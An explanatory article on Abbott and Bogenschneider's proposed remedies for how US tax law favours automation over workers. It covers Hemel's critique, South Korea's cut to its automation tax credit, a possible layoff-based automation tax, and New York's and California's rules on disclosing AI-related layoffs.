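# Remedies proposed by Bret Bogenschneider and Ryan Abbott for taxing automation

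## What the remedies are meant to correct

A robot tax is a tax, or a change to existing taxes, aimed at firms that use machines in place of employees. *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, by Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, two legal scholars then at the University of Surrey in England, argues that US tax law favours machines over workers and that governments lose revenue when machines replace workers. It circulated as a working paper in 2017 and appeared in the *Harvard Law & Policy Review* in 2018. Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed five remedies: denying firms tax deductions for automation, an "automation tax" on layoffs, tax preferences for human workers, a corporate self-employment tax and a higher corporate tax rate. By "robot" or "automated worker" they mean any machine or software that does work a firm would otherwise pay a person to do.

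Taxing robots was in the news while Abbott and Bogenschneider were writing. In February 2017 the European Parliament rejected a proposal to tax the owners of robots and spend the money on displaced workers, fearing it would stifle innovation. The next day Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said governments should tax companies' use of robots to slow automation and fund other kinds of employment. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's argument "profoundly misguided". Most policy proposals of the time dealt with retraining and social benefits. Abbott and Bogenschneider thought these proposals overlooked both that the tax system was encouraging automation and that automation would shrink the tax revenue needed for retraining and benefits.

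Bogenschneider and Abbott wanted to protect government revenue and to achieve tax neutrality, which means taxing alternatives equally so that a firm chooses between a person and a machine for non-tax reasons. Neutrality alone does not protect revenue. If Congress abolished payroll taxes, for instance, it would remove one tax reason to prefer machines but collect much less money. Even under a neutral system, a firm that automates because the machine is better still takes a wage out of the tax base. In *How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers*, a 2017 summary of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they wrote that neutrality "will not solve the problem of reduced tax remittances". They also allowed for a more aggressive policy of setting taxes above the neutral level to discourage automation, much as governments do with tobacco and alcohol.

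### Three tax advantages of automation

The first advantage is that a firm pays no payroll taxes on a machine. These taxes on wages, which Bogenschneider and Abbott call wage taxes, fund Social Security (federal pensions and disability benefits) and Medicare (federal health insurance, mainly for older people). Employer and employee each pay 6.2% of wages for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*. Employees alone pay a further 0.9% on wages above $200,000. The Social Security tax applies only to wages up to an annual cap of $184,500 in 2026 and $192,300 in 2027, as Blake (2026) reported in *Social Security change will see workers pay $484 more in 2027*.

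Abbott and Bogenschneider wrongly apply the 2017 cap of $127,200 to Medicare tax, which has no cap. The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* lists that figure as the Social Security limit and shows no limit on Medicare earnings after 1993. The error matters to anyone designing a tax to replace the payroll tax lost to automation. At 2026 rates, an employer pays $4,590 in payroll tax on a salary of $60,000, or 7.65%, and $17,239 on a salary of $400,000, or about 4.3%. Replacing a highly paid professional with software therefore saves the employer a smaller percentage of salary in payroll tax than replacing a clerk does.

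The second advantage is timing. Firms can deduct both wages and equipment from their income before they work out their tax. They deduct wages as they pay them, but the rules for equipment have often allowed accelerated depreciation, which means deducting the cost faster than the equipment loses value. Bogenschneider and Abbott compare a robot that costs $100,000 and lasts seven years with an employee who earns $100,000 in total over the same seven years. The firm might deduct $50,000 of the robot's cost in the first year, $30,000 in the second, $10,000 in the third and smaller amounts after that. It would deduct one seventh of the wages each year. Since a tax saving is worth more today than in five years, the authors conclude that the robot has the better tax treatment.

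The law has since moved further in the direction they described. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of December 2017 cut the top federal corporate tax rate from 35% to a flat 21%, which made every deduction worth less, but it also let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year. Under the act, the share they could deduct fell in steps from 2023, reaching 40% for 2025, and the deduction was due to end in 2027 (Thomson Reuters, *IRS Provides Guidance on Post-OBBB Bonus Depreciation*). A second tax act, signed on July 4, 2025, made the 100% deduction permanent (EY, 2025) for eligible property acquired after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026).

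The 2025 act lets firms expense certain buildings used in domestic manufacturing, as well as machines. Firms previously had to spread the cost of these buildings over as long as 39 years (BDO, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Expands 100% Depreciation Expensing Opportunities*). The act also made the expensing of research and development costs permanent (KPMG 2025). Such costs make up much of the cost of a software "robot". But a firm that rents software by the month gets no timing advantage, because it deducts the fees as it pays them, just as it deducts wages.

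The third advantage comes from indirect taxes on goods and services, such as retail sales tax in the United States and value-added tax in most other countries. Workers pay these taxes when they spend their wages. Bogenschneider and Abbott argue that employers bear part of the cost because they have to pay workers enough to cover it, and that they avoid this cost when they use machines, which buy nothing. Many states also exempt business machinery from sales tax. This advantage is the hardest of the three to measure because its size depends on how much sales taxes raise pay.

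Abbott and Bogenschneider show how such advantages could change a firm's decision. In their example, a robot costs $50,000 over some period and an employee who produces the same output costs $45,000. Without taxes, the firm would keep the employee and save $5,000. Tax benefits reduce the robot's cost to $40,000, so the firm buys the robot and saves $5,000 that way instead. The logic is sound, but they simply assume the $10,000 tax benefit. The employer's payroll taxes on a $45,000 wage come to about $3,440, which would not by themselves close the original $5,000 gap. The example shows how a tax can reverse a choice, but not how often it does.

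The economists Daron Acemoglu and Andrea Manera of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University have tried to measure the whole difference between the tax rates on labour and capital. They estimated that the effective rate on labour was about 25% over some four decades, while the rate on equipment, software and structures was about 15% in the 1990s and about 5% in the two decades after that. Watson reports their results in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, a critical article for the Tax Foundation, a think tank. The estimates predate the 2025 act.

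Watson has two objections to Abbott and Bogenschneider's argument. First, the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found that capital bore higher taxes than labour over the twentieth century, and only slightly lower ones by 2018. Second, Watson distinguishes the average tax rate, which is tax as a share of all income, from the marginal rate, which is the tax on the next dollar. Suppose a firm expenses a $100 machine whose future income is worth exactly $100 today. At a 21% rate, it saves $21 in tax now and later pays tax worth $21 today. The marginal rate on that investment is zero, whatever the firm's average rate. Watson concludes that expensing treats machines like wages, which firms can already deduct in full. Abbott and Bogenschneider prefer average rates, because a company that pays very little tax overall can still correctly describe its marginal rate as high. But the marginal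 rate is the relevant one for judging whether tax changes a particular purchase decision. Average rates bear more on their second aim, raising revenue.

### The revenue estimate

Abbott and Bogenschneider estimate the lost tax revenue by multiplying the wages at risk from automation by the share of income that workers pay in tax. The McKinsey Global Institute had estimated in January 2017 that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities, which accounted for $2.7 trillion a year in US wages. Bogenschneider had earlier calculated that workers pay between 25% and 55% of their income in taxes of all kinds. Abbott and Bogenschneider do not state the result, but it is roughly $0.7 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. They call the method "very rough" and say the loss could be hundreds of billions "or even trillions" of dollars, though the top of the range is below two trillion.

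The calculation treats everything that firms could automate as if they had automated it. It also assumes that displaced workers find no other taxable work. The history that Bogenschneider and Abbott recount gives reason to doubt this. Farming employed 41% of the US workforce in 1900 and under 2% in 2000, but unemployment did not rise by 39 points, because people moved into other jobs. The calculation also leaves out what happens to the $2.7 trillion that firms no longer pay in wages. Some of it would become profit, which the government also taxes. If all of it became corporate profit taxed at 21%, the government would recover $567 billion, and the net loss would fall to between about $0.1 trillion and $0.9 trillion. If firms paid only 10%, a rate Bogenschneider and Abbott think many technology companies stay below, the government would recover $270 billion, and the net loss would be between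 about $0.4 trillion and $1.2 trillion. The calculation also omits the extra spending on benefits for people without work, which would add to the government's loss.

There was little sign of a loss on this scale by late 2026. The Social Security Administration's published formula ties the wage cap to the national average wage with a two-year delay, so the cap's rise from $184,500 to $192,300 implies that average wages grew by about 4% in 2025. This is weak evidence, because average pay can rise while employment falls, particularly if the lowest paid lose their jobs first. Total wages and payroll tax receipts would be a better test. Still, the $0.7 to $1.5 trillion is best read as the tax now attached to work that machines could in principle do, not as a forecast.

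### Hemel's objection and Bogenschneider's reply

Daniel Hemel, then at the University of Chicago Law School, published the most thorough critique of the diagnosis in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020). He argued that the supposed bias depends on an unstated choice about what a government ought to tax. He imagines two people, Bart and Lisa, who each earn $10 and face a 40% tax. Bart spends his remaining $6 at once. Lisa saves hers for a year at 10% interest. Under a pure income tax, she also pays 40% on the interest and ends up with $6.36. If the tax on interest is 20%, she ends up with $6.48. Under a consumption tax, which people pay only on what they spend, she would have $6.60.

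US law resembles the middle case because it taxes income from capital, but often lightly. It favours Lisa compared with a pure income tax and penalises her compared with a consumption tax. Hemel concludes that nobody can call the law biased towards capital without first defending income as the proper thing to tax, and Abbott and Bogenschneider do not offer that defence.

In *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, Bogenschneider (2020) replied that he and Abbott had described the existing tax system and had not set out to design an ideal one. Hemel's remarks about baselines criticised the standard by which scholars judge the tax system, and any claim that a system is not neutral needs such a standard. Bogenschneider misread the remarks as a complaint that firms game the system when they claim lawful deductions.

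Hemel then assessed the claim about timing against an explicit standard, the choice a firm would make in a world without taxes. He pointed out that the original comparison sets $100,000 spent today against $100,000 spread over seven years, which are not equal costs. At an interest rate of 10%, seven yearly payments of $14,286 are worth only $69,549 today, so the fair comparison is with a robot at that price.

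Hemel's example doesn't include a tax rate. At the current 21% rate, expensing the robot saves the firm $14,605 in tax immediately. Deducting the wages saves $3,000 a year for seven years, which has the same present value. The employer's payroll tax, 7.65% of wages, then makes the worker more expensive than the robot.

| Present value at 10% | Robot | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Price or wages | $69,549 | $69,549 |
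| Income tax saved by deducting it | −$14,605 | −$14,605 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $0 | $5,320 |
| Income tax saved by deducting payroll tax | $0 | −$1,117 |
| Cost to the firm | $54,944 | $59,147 |

The same method shows the flaw in the original example. Expensing a $100,000 robot saves $21,000 in tax, $6,395 more than the wage deductions save. But the robot costs $30,451 more than the worker in present value, so the extra tax saving is far too small to justify the purchase.

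In Hemel's account, the firm that hires a worker can invest the $69,549, deduct it, and draw on the investment to pay the wages. One of Bogenschneider's two replies on timing was that if the investment is a machine for the business, the firm would do even better to replace the worker as well and run two robots. This reply fails because two robots cost twice as much, and Hemel's comparison holds the outlay fixed.

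Bogenschneider's stronger reply is that a firm that puts the money into an ordinary interest-bearing investment gets no deduction and pays tax on the interest. He gives no figures, but the effect can be calculated from Hemel's. A 21% tax on 10% interest leaves 7.9%. At that rate, the firm would have to set aside $58,959 to cover seven years of wages, after allowing for the tax deductions for those wages, compared with a net cost of $54,944 for the robot. The robot is therefore about $4,000 cheaper even before payroll tax. Hemel's equality holds exactly under a tax on cash flow, or for a firm whose alternative is another investment that it can also expense. US law allows expensing for equipment but not for bank deposits. Some timing bias therefore remains for firms with spare cash, though it is smaller than the 2018 article implied, and it would favour any machine, including one that makes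 workers more productive.

Hemel answered the payroll tax argument separately in a footnote. Economists generally hold that workers bear the employer's share of the tax as well as their own, because employers offer lower wages to make up for it. If so, the $4,203 difference in the table disappears, because the worker's wage is already lower by the amount of the tax and the firm has no reason to prefer the robot. Hemel acknowledged that some research finds otherwise, but said that those who blame payroll taxes for automation must explain why the standard view is mistaken. Bogenschneider's response to Hemel contains no estimate of the employers' share. The standard view assumes that wages can fall, but a legal minimum wage prevents that for the lowest-paid workers, so for them, at least, the payroll tax gap is likely to be real.

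Hemel's last objection concerns tax revenue. He argued that a robot is only partly capital, because much of its price pays the engineers who designed it. A bar that replaces its bartenders with machines is in effect hiring engineers elsewhere, who also pay tax, often at higher rates. Hemel calculated that the marginal rate on wages runs from about 7% for the lowest-paid worker without children to about 40% for the highest-paid. Shifting income from bartenders to engineers could therefore raise federal revenue. It would move money from payroll taxes to income tax, but Congress could transfer the difference to Social Security and Medicare. Hemel saw one large exception in the founders of technology companies, who can hold their earnings as shares and may never pay income tax on the gain.

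Bogenschneider first answered that accountants treat robots as capital assets, which is true but does not show who receives the money. His better answer was that part of a robot's price is profit on its software and patents rather than wages, and a multinational can move that profit abroad by transfer pricing, which means setting the prices its units charge each other so that profit appears in a low-tax country such as the Cayman Islands. The engineers may also work outside the United States. This answer seriously weakens the hope that revenue would hold up by itself, but it does not address Hemel's point about engineers who do work in the United States and draw salaries. Neither author estimates how the price of a typical robot divides between American wages and mobile profit, and the size of any revenue loss depends largely on that division.

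Hemel thought there were good reasons to resist cuts in existing taxes on capital: founders can disguise pay as capital gains, some investors earn far more than a normal return, and a tax on wages alone cannot reach money that was taxed too lightly in the past. A tax on income from capital might also fall on people who were lucky in the family they were born into. These reasons would apply even in an economy without robots, and Hemel considered the claim that the tax system favors robots a distraction from them.

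## Changing existing taxes: deductions, relief for human workers and the corporate rate

Three of the remedies adjust existing taxes. Congress could take deductions away from firms that automate, give tax relief to firms that employ people, or raise the corporate tax rate for all companies.

### Disallowing deductions

A disallowance rule denies a firm a deduction it could otherwise claim. Abbott and Bogenschneider modelled theirs on the "phase-outs" that limit tax breaks for people with higher incomes. When they wrote, a single person with an income above $80,000 could not deduct student loan interest. Their rule would depend on a firm's level of automation instead of its income. Above some threshold, the firm would lose part of its depreciation and other deductions for automated workers. In an example that is not theirs, if a firm had $1 million of such deductions and the rule disallowed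 40% of them, its taxable income would rise by $400,000 and its tax, at the current 21% rate, by $84,000.

The Treasury would have to decide how to measure automation and where to set the threshold, and Abbott and Bogenschneider suggest no formula. A count of robots per employee would miss software. A ratio of equipment to payroll would class a power station as highly automated even if it had never replaced a worker with a machine. The rule would also need to phase in gradually above the threshold. If the whole 40% applied at once, a firm just below the threshold could owe an extra $84,000 for buying one more small machine.

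Ending the acceleration of a deduction is much milder than ending the deduction itself. Firms can deduct wages in full, so a firm that could deduct none of a robot's price would be taxed more heavily on the robot than on a worker. In the earlier comparison, based on Hemel's figures, the robot's price and the worker's wages over seven years are each worth $69,549 today, and the worker costs the firm $59,147 after tax, including the employer's payroll tax.

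| Treatment of the robot's price | Robot's cost after tax | Compared with the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Full deduction in the first year | $54,944 | $4,203 cheaper |
| Equal deductions over seven years | $59,391 | $244 dearer |
| First-year deduction, 40% disallowed | $60,786 | $1,639 dearer |
| No deduction | $69,549 | $10,402 dearer |

On these figures, either spreading the deduction over the robot's life or disallowing about 29% of a first-year deduction would be almost exactly neutral. But the neutral percentage varies by firm. A firm that would otherwise keep its cash in a taxable deposit gains more from immediate expensing, so it would have to lose about 58% of the deduction before the robot and the worker cost the same. If workers bear the employer's payroll tax through lower wages, the gap in the first row disappears, and any disallowance makes the robot cost more than the worker.

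Abbott and Bogenschneider also propose that states refuse any exemption or refund of sales tax or value-added tax (VAT) on the purchase and upkeep of automated workers. With a 6% sales tax, a $100,000 machine would cost $6,000 more. In a country with a 20% VAT, refusing the refund would add $20,000, nearly as much as losing the whole income tax deduction in the United States. This remedy is simple only if a state ends the exemption for all business machinery, because singling out robots would require the state to define them.

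Abbott and Bogenschneider concede that disallowance does not restore the payroll tax base that funds social insurance. It also raises little compared with payroll tax. Disallowing 40% of the deduction for a $100,000 robot raises $8,400 once, while an employer and employee together pay $9,180 in payroll tax every year on a $60,000 salary.

### South Korea's reduced tax credit

South Korea came closest to trying disallowance. In August 2017, Moon Jae-in's government announced that it would cut a tax break for companies that invest in automation equipment, as Yoon reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*. Newspapers called the plan the world's first robot tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider cited it as a partial use of their first remedy and described it as a cut in deductions. The tax break was actually a credit, which is subtracted directly from the tax bill, and firms received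 it on top of their ordinary depreciation.

The credit dated from 2002. According to Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, a dissertation with a co-written chapter on the reform, the credit fell from 2018 from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept 7%. A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on robots therefore received $3,000 instead of $5,000. At the 24% tax rate in Braun's example, the $2,000 reduction is equivalent to disallowing about 8% of the deduction.

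South Korea kept subsidising automation after it cut the credit. The law that made the cut also extended the credit's expiry from the end of 2017 to the end of 2019. Braun calculates that ordinary depreciation plus a 3% credit was still worth $22,459 in present value on a $100,000 machine, more than the $21,275 a firm would get from deducting 40% of the price in the first year. Kovacev (2020), in *A Taxing Dilemma*, a review of attempts to write robot taxes into law, rejected the label "robot tax" because the subsidy continued.

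Installations of industrial robots in South Korea fell in 2017 for the first time since 2012, but Kovacev thought it unclear whether the tax change was the cause. The lower rates did not apply until the following year. To test the reform's effect, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, compared industries and firms that it affected with those it did not. They found that industries with a larger share of affected firms installed fewer robots after the reform. In the version of the study in Braun's dissertation, installations in Korean industries fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan.

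This is a surprisingly large response to a measure that raised the cost of a robot by about 2%. The new government was also cutting research credits for large firms and raising several other taxes, and the corporate tax rate changed for the biggest companies in the same year. The researchers removed those companies from their data on individual firms, but the robot figures cover whole industries. They also suggest that the reform changed what firms expected of future policy. The 28% is therefore a poor guide to what a similar cut would do elsewhere. The direction of the effect is believable, especially since Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, found that a Japanese tax credit increased robot adoption among eligible firms.

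The evidence on jobs is weaker. Holtmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only firms with easier access to finance hired more. These firms also had better turnover and profit, which suggests that the credit had led them to buy machines that were not worth their cost. This supports Abbott and Bogenschneider's claim that taxes can cause inefficient automation. Firms that were short of finance invested less and did not hire to make up for it. Braun also summarises a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that employment rose by about 3.8% in firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won, but that earnings per worker fell.

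South Korea's debate has since moved to new taxes on robots and on tokens, the units AI companies use to measure how much their models are used. Business leaders there warn that such taxes would slow investment just as their companies need to expand their use of AI, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times (2025).

### Defining a robot

Any rule that treats robots differently from other machines needs a definition. Kisska-Schulze and Mock (2021), in *The Robotic Revolution*, argue that nobody can define "robot" for tax purposes because its characteristics are not clearly delineated, and that Congress should not impose a robot tax. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, has a precise definition that counts only reprogrammable industrial manipulators that move in three or more axes, which leaves out self-service tills and all software. A European Union definition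 of "smart autonomous robots" also requires a physical body.

Abbott and Bogenschneider give no legal definition of a robot and would leave the criteria to the Treasury. Their examples of automation include self-service tills at McDonald's and software that diagnoses patients. A test broad enough to cover both would have to depend on whether the firm would otherwise have paid a person to do the work, which is hard to establish. For example, spreadsheets do work that clerks once did, but few firms that buy spreadsheet software today would otherwise hire a clerk.

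Bogenschneider replied that owners already have to classify every machine for tax. A dishwasher in a restaurant is treated differently from one at home, and the owner reports which it is, subject to an audit by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Tax officials also deal with hard questions of fact about home offices and hobby farms. These examples show that self-reporting and audits could cope with a robot rule once Congress had written a workable test, but they don't supply that test. The present rules depend on what a machine is and how its owner uses it, which an auditor can check much more easily than whether the machine takes the place of an employee.

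The South Korean government avoided the problem by listing the equipment that qualified for its credit, such as process control systems and warehouse loading machinery. Kovacev points out that such a list works better for a benefit than for a tax. Firms that want a credit will press the government to add new technology to the list. If being listed meant a disallowance, firms would keep quiet about new technology or argue that the list didn't cover theirs, and officials would have to update it themselves.

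Narrow definitions are easier to write. A 2017 bill in the Swiss canton of Geneva, which did not get beyond committee, covered any payment device that customers can use without help from store staff. Nevada's tax on rides in autonomous vehicles uses an engineering standard for levels of driving automation. Kovacev prefers this approach to a general robot tax but acknowledges that it would protect only a few kinds of job. Congress could avoid the need for a definition by ending accelerated depreciation for all equipment, but this would also raise the cost of machines that make workers more productive.

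### Tax relief for human workers

The third remedy keeps the tax treatment of machines unchanged and improves the treatment of workers. Abbott and Bogenschneider suggest a separate tax preference for workers to match each of the three tax advantages of automation.

Congress could match automation's payroll tax advantage by repealing the employer's contributions to Social Security and Medicare. An employer would save $4,590 a year on a salary of $60,000, or $3,626 after losing the income tax deduction for those contributions. Payroll and self-employment contributions made up about 34.6% of net federal tax collections in the IRS figures that Abbott and Bogenschneider used, and employers pay roughly half. Based on total collections of nearly $3 trillion in 2015, repeal would reduce federal revenue by about $500 billion a year. Business income taxes made up only 11.7% of collections, so they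 would have had to raise about two and a half times as much to fill the gap.

Abbott and Bogenschneider recognise that repeal would bring forward the insolvency of Social Security unless Congress replaced the money. It would also subsidise every job, including those no machine can do. If workers bear the employer's contributions, repeal would eventually raise wages without giving firms a new reason to prefer workers to robots. An exemption for low wages would cost less and help where the minimum wage stops employers from passing the tax on to workers.

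Firms could deduct future wages early to match accelerated depreciation. If a firm expects to pay a worker $100,000 in equal amounts over seven years and deducts all of it in the first year, the deduction is worth $6,395 more than if it were spread over the seven years, the same gain as from expensing a $100,000 robot. This more than offsets the robot's $4,203 advantage in the earlier comparison.

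Unlike a firm that expenses a robot it has already bought, a firm that deducts future wages may never pay them, because the worker may leave. If the worker leaves after two years, the firm has deducted $71,429 that it will never pay. Abbott and Bogenschneider do not provide for this. The obvious remedy is to add the unpaid amount back to the firm's income, which would recover $15,000 in tax. Unless the government also charged interest, the firm would have had a free two-year loan of $15,000, and firms with high staff turnover could get such loans repeatedly. The rule would also have to specify whether a firm could apply the deduction to a replacement worker's wages, and what happens if the firm goes bankrupt.

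South Korea has dealt with a similar problem in a tax credit for employers, which the government took back if a firm's employment fell. KPMG's *2025 Tax Reform* reports that the country has abolished this clawback, generally for tax years from 2026, and now gives larger credits to employers that keep their staff longer. Paying the benefit as employment continues is much easier to administer. Employers lose the early payment that was supposed to match accelerated depreciation, but a larger credit could make up for that.

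The final preference would compensate for indirect taxes. A state might, for example, give employers a credit for the sales tax their workers pay. If a worker earning $45,000 spends half of that on goods taxed at 6%, the credit would be $1,350. If sales tax has raised the worker's wages by less than that, the credit would exceed the tax's cost to the employer.

Kovacev favours a simpler form of relief, in which the wages a firm pays limit how much of a tax benefit it can claim. US law set a wage-based limit on a deduction for domestic production, which Congress has since repealed, and it sets one on the current deduction for businesses whose owners pay the tax on their profits. Such a rule needs no definition of a robot, but it may pay firms for hiring they would have done anyway, or encourage them to keep staff with nothing to do. Businesses can also meet the limit on the current deduction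 through the cost of their tangible property, which weakens the link to employment.

### A higher corporate tax rate

A much higher corporate tax rate would move some of the tax burden from labour to capital. Abbott and Bogenschneider argue that it need not discourage growing firms that reinvest their profits. Suppose a company earns $1 million and spends $900,000 of it on equipment it can expense. It pays tax on the remaining $100,000, so raising the rate from 21% to 35% would cost it $14,000. A company with the same profit and no investment would pay $140,000 more.

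A higher corporate rate also makes the deductions for robots more valuable. A $100,000 deduction saves a firm $35,000 at a 35% rate, $21,000 at 21% and nothing at 0%. Abbott and Bogenschneider therefore warn that raising the rate would strengthen the incentive to automate that accelerated deductions create, and say that Congress should combine the increase with their other proposals.

A higher rate affects the choice between a robot and a worker less than these figures suggest, because it also makes wage deductions more valuable. It does increase the benefit of deducting early. For the firm that would otherwise hold its cash in a taxable deposit, the robot in the earlier comparison is about $4,000 cheaper than the worker before payroll tax when the rate is 21%, and about $5,700 cheaper when it is 35%. If the firm had to spread the robot's deduction evenly over seven years, the difference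 would be only about $300 at the lower rate and $450 at the higher one. Abbott and Bogenschneider's advice to combine the remedies is therefore sound, and ending accelerated depreciation is the obvious one to combine with a higher rate. Disallowing deductions would also have a larger effect at a higher rate, since losing 40% of a $1 million deduction would cost a firm $140,000 at 35%, compared with $84,000 at 21%.

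A higher corporate tax rate does not favour the robot if the firm's alternative is another investment that it can expense. Payroll taxes are deductible, so the robot's $4,203 advantage would fall to $3,458 at a 35% rate.

Abbott and Bogenschneider list several other drawbacks of a higher rate. It applies to every company with taxable profits, including those that have not automated anything. It may deter investors who take the headline rate as a sign of a country's attitude to business, although economists and tax lawyers disagree about how far investment follows tax rates. Companies may also pass the tax on through higher prices or lower wages, and lower wages would put some of the cost on the people the remedy is meant to help.

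Raising the corporate rate would be politically difficult. Abbott and Bogenschneider thought an increase might be unfeasible, and Congress had cut the rate only a few months before their article appeared. Even returning it to 35% would raise the tax on each dollar of taxable corporate profit by two thirds.

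## New charges on firms that automate: a layoff tax and a substitute payroll tax

The other two remedies create new taxes. A firm would owe the automation tax when it replaced employees with machines, and the corporate self-employment tax when its profits were high compared with what it paid its staff.

### The automation tax

Abbott and Bogenschneider modelled the automation tax on unemployment insurance. US employers fund unemployment benefits through a tax, and many states use experience rating, which sets each employer's rate by its record of layoffs. For example, a state might charge 1% of taxable payroll to a firm with few layoffs and 4% to a firm with many. On a taxable payroll of $10 million, a run of layoffs would then raise a firm's annual bill from $100,000 to $400,000 in later years. David Ratner of the Federal Reserve Board, whose 2013 paper Abbott and Bogenschneider cite, wrote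 that experience rating was meant to stabilise employment by making firms with high turnover bear the cost of benefits. No other country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, financed its unemployment insurance by penalising layoffs.

Under the proposal, states would give their layoff data to the federal government. The Treasury would decide which layoffs automation had caused, and firms would pay an extra federal tax on those. Abbott and Bogenschneider set no rate. Suppose a firm automates 120 jobs that each paid $50,000 a year, and the tax is 15.3% of the lost wages, the combined payroll tax rate for employer and employee. The firm would owe $918,000 a year, or $7,650 per job.

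A tax at that rate would replace the payroll tax on the lost jobs but not the workers' income tax. If the workers found new jobs at the same pay, the government would also collect payroll tax from their new employers and end up with more revenue than before. Congress would therefore have to decide how long a firm keeps paying for each layoff, which the proposal leaves open. Three years of the illustrative charge would total about $2.75 million.

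An employer that cuts a $50,000 job saves $53,825 a year, including its share of payroll tax. A charge of $7,650, or 15.3% of the salary, would reduce the saving to $46,175, so it would change the employer's decision only if the machine cost between $46,175 and $53,825 a year. Half that charge, $3,825, would cancel the employer's payroll tax saving. The 15.3% rate therefore goes beyond tax neutrality, but it is the rate that protects Social Security and Medicare revenue.

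Abbott and Bogenschneider acknowledge that the tax would raise many firms' effective tax rates and make the tax system more complex, which in economic theory makes a country less attractive to investors. Firms might also rush through layoffs before the law took effect, or while Congress was debating it. To prevent this, Abbott and Bogenschneider would measure employment from an earlier date, which they call "a practical necessity". For example, if the tax began in January 2028 but used January 2027 as its starting point, a firm that shrank from 1,000 employees to 880 during 2027 could owe tax on 120 jobs. The starting point would have to come before firms knew about the bill, so some firms would owe tax on layoffs that were untaxed when they made them. A fall in headcount also does not show that automation caused it.

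### Deciding which layoffs automation caused

A state can rate an employer by counting its layoffs, whatever their cause, but the Treasury would have to identify causes, and a layoff can have several. For example, a call centre with 240 employees might lose a quarter of its customers and install software that cuts the work per customer by a third, so that it needs only 120 people. If the Treasury allows for the lost customers first, they account for 60 layoffs and the software for the other 60. If it allows for the software first, the software accounts for 80. At $7,650 per job, the tax would be $459,000 by the first method and $612,000 by the second. If the law counted every layoff to which automation had substantially contributed, the tax could be the full $918,000.

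Existing layoff notices provide little help. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs but not to give a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about automation in its version of the notice. Employers must indicate by checkbox whether the job losses are related to "technological innovation or automation" (Gutstein and Uddin 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

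In nearly a year, 162 employers in New York filed more than 750 notices affecting almost 28,300 workers, and none of the employers cited AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley filed notices without selecting automation, although all three had discussed adopting AI tools (HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026)).

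Public announcements attribute far more layoffs to AI than the New York notices do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Goldman Sachs put layoffs blamed on AI at 208,000 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). At the illustrative $7,650 per job, an automation tax would raise about $1.1 billion a year on Challenger's count, $1.6 billion on Goldman's and nothing on the New York notices. Even the highest figure is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Abbott and Bogenschneider feared governments would lose.

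The National Law Review suggests that either AI is not yet causing mass layoffs in New York or the reporting system is failing to detect them, since the legislature never amended the WARN statute itself to require the disclosure. The announcements make under-reporting plausible, but they are weak evidence too, because a company may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI rather than that its sales are falling. New York's labour department does question employers about their notices and sometimes audits them, so a lack of enforcement staff does not fully explain the result. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

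A tax would give firms a much stronger reason to deny that they had automated jobs. Ticking New York's box creates no tax bill, but under an automation tax the same answer could cost the firm in the example $918,000 a year.

California has written a more detailed rule, which takes effect in July 2027. An employer must say when AI or other automated technology has caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" (CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026)). It must also give the number of jobs, their occupations and locations, the functions it will automate and the type of technology. A tax auditor could check these details. But the law covers only workplaces with at least 75 employees, and a mass layoff means at least 50 people within 30 days. An employer could dismiss 120 people in three groups of 40, each more than 30 days apart, without reaching that number. The bill kept the existing penalties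 (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026)), and an employer that fails to give notice faces a civil penalty of at most $500 a day. The illustrative tax comes to about $2,500 a day, so the penalty would do little to deter a firm from hiding taxable layoffs.

Collecting reports is cheap. California's employment department expected an earlier and broader version of the bill to cost it a one-time $1.8 million plus at least $400,000 a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). Checking whether the reports are true would cost more, especially if companies had money at stake and hired lawyers to contest the findings.

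Congress has considered national reporting but has not introduced a tax based on it. According to Giella, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under it, both private firms and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI. House members introduced a version in June 2026. Such a law would give the Treasury data from every state, but the data would still depend on employers' accounts of why they cut jobs. Unemployment insurance records also cover smaller layoffs, but they were designed to establish who qualifies for benefits, and a worker qualifies whether the layoff resulted from automation or lost business.

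Congress could avoid having to determine why firms laid off workers by taxing all layoffs more heavily, which would amount to a stronger form of experience rating. The tax would also fall on firms that were shrinking because they had lost business. Alternatively, Congress could presume that automation caused any layoffs within, say, a year of a large purchase of automated equipment, and let the firm prove otherwise. That would make it harder for firms to hide that automation caused a layoff, but would require a definition of automated equipment.

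### Firms that automate without layoffs

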